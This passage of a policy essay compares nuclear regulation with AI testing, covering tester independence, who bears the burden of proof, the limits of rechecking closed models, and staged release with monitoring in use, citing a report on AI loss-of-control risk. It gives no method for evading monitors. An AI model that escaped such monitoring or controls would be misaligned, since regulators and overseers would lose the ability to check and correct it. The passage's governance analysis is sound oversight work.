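The lessons about people and organisations carry over best because they do not depend on physics. Testers should disclose their other clients, sign their own conclusions and have their disagreements recorded. A regulator also needs staff who understand the advice it buys. This expertise matters even more for AI, because officials have no established theory for checking whether a result is plausible.

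The burden of proof also carries over to AI testing, but its effects are harsher there. A reactor applicant can usually show by calculation and experiment that a plant stays within its limits. Hatz describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", under which AI developers would have to show that certain risks stay below set thresholds. In the invented case, the evidence cannot show that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, so the release has to wait if the developer bears the burden of proof and goes ahead if the government does. Lawmakers should decide in advance who bears it, because the head of the regulator will have only six days.

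Independent recalculation only partly carries over to AI testing. The NRC can build its own computer model of a reactor from the applicant's drawings, but an AI tester cannot rebuild a closed AI model. A second team can therefore design different tasks but must run them on the developer's model.

The nuclear practice of inspecting a plant throughout its life suits AI well, but a long review before start-up does not. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* treats tests before release as necessary but not as the main means of control. It favours releasing a model in stages, monitoring it in use, handling incidents and requiring repeated authorisation. Under this approach, any finding on day 30 of the invented case would be provisional, and the testers would still need access to the model after its release.
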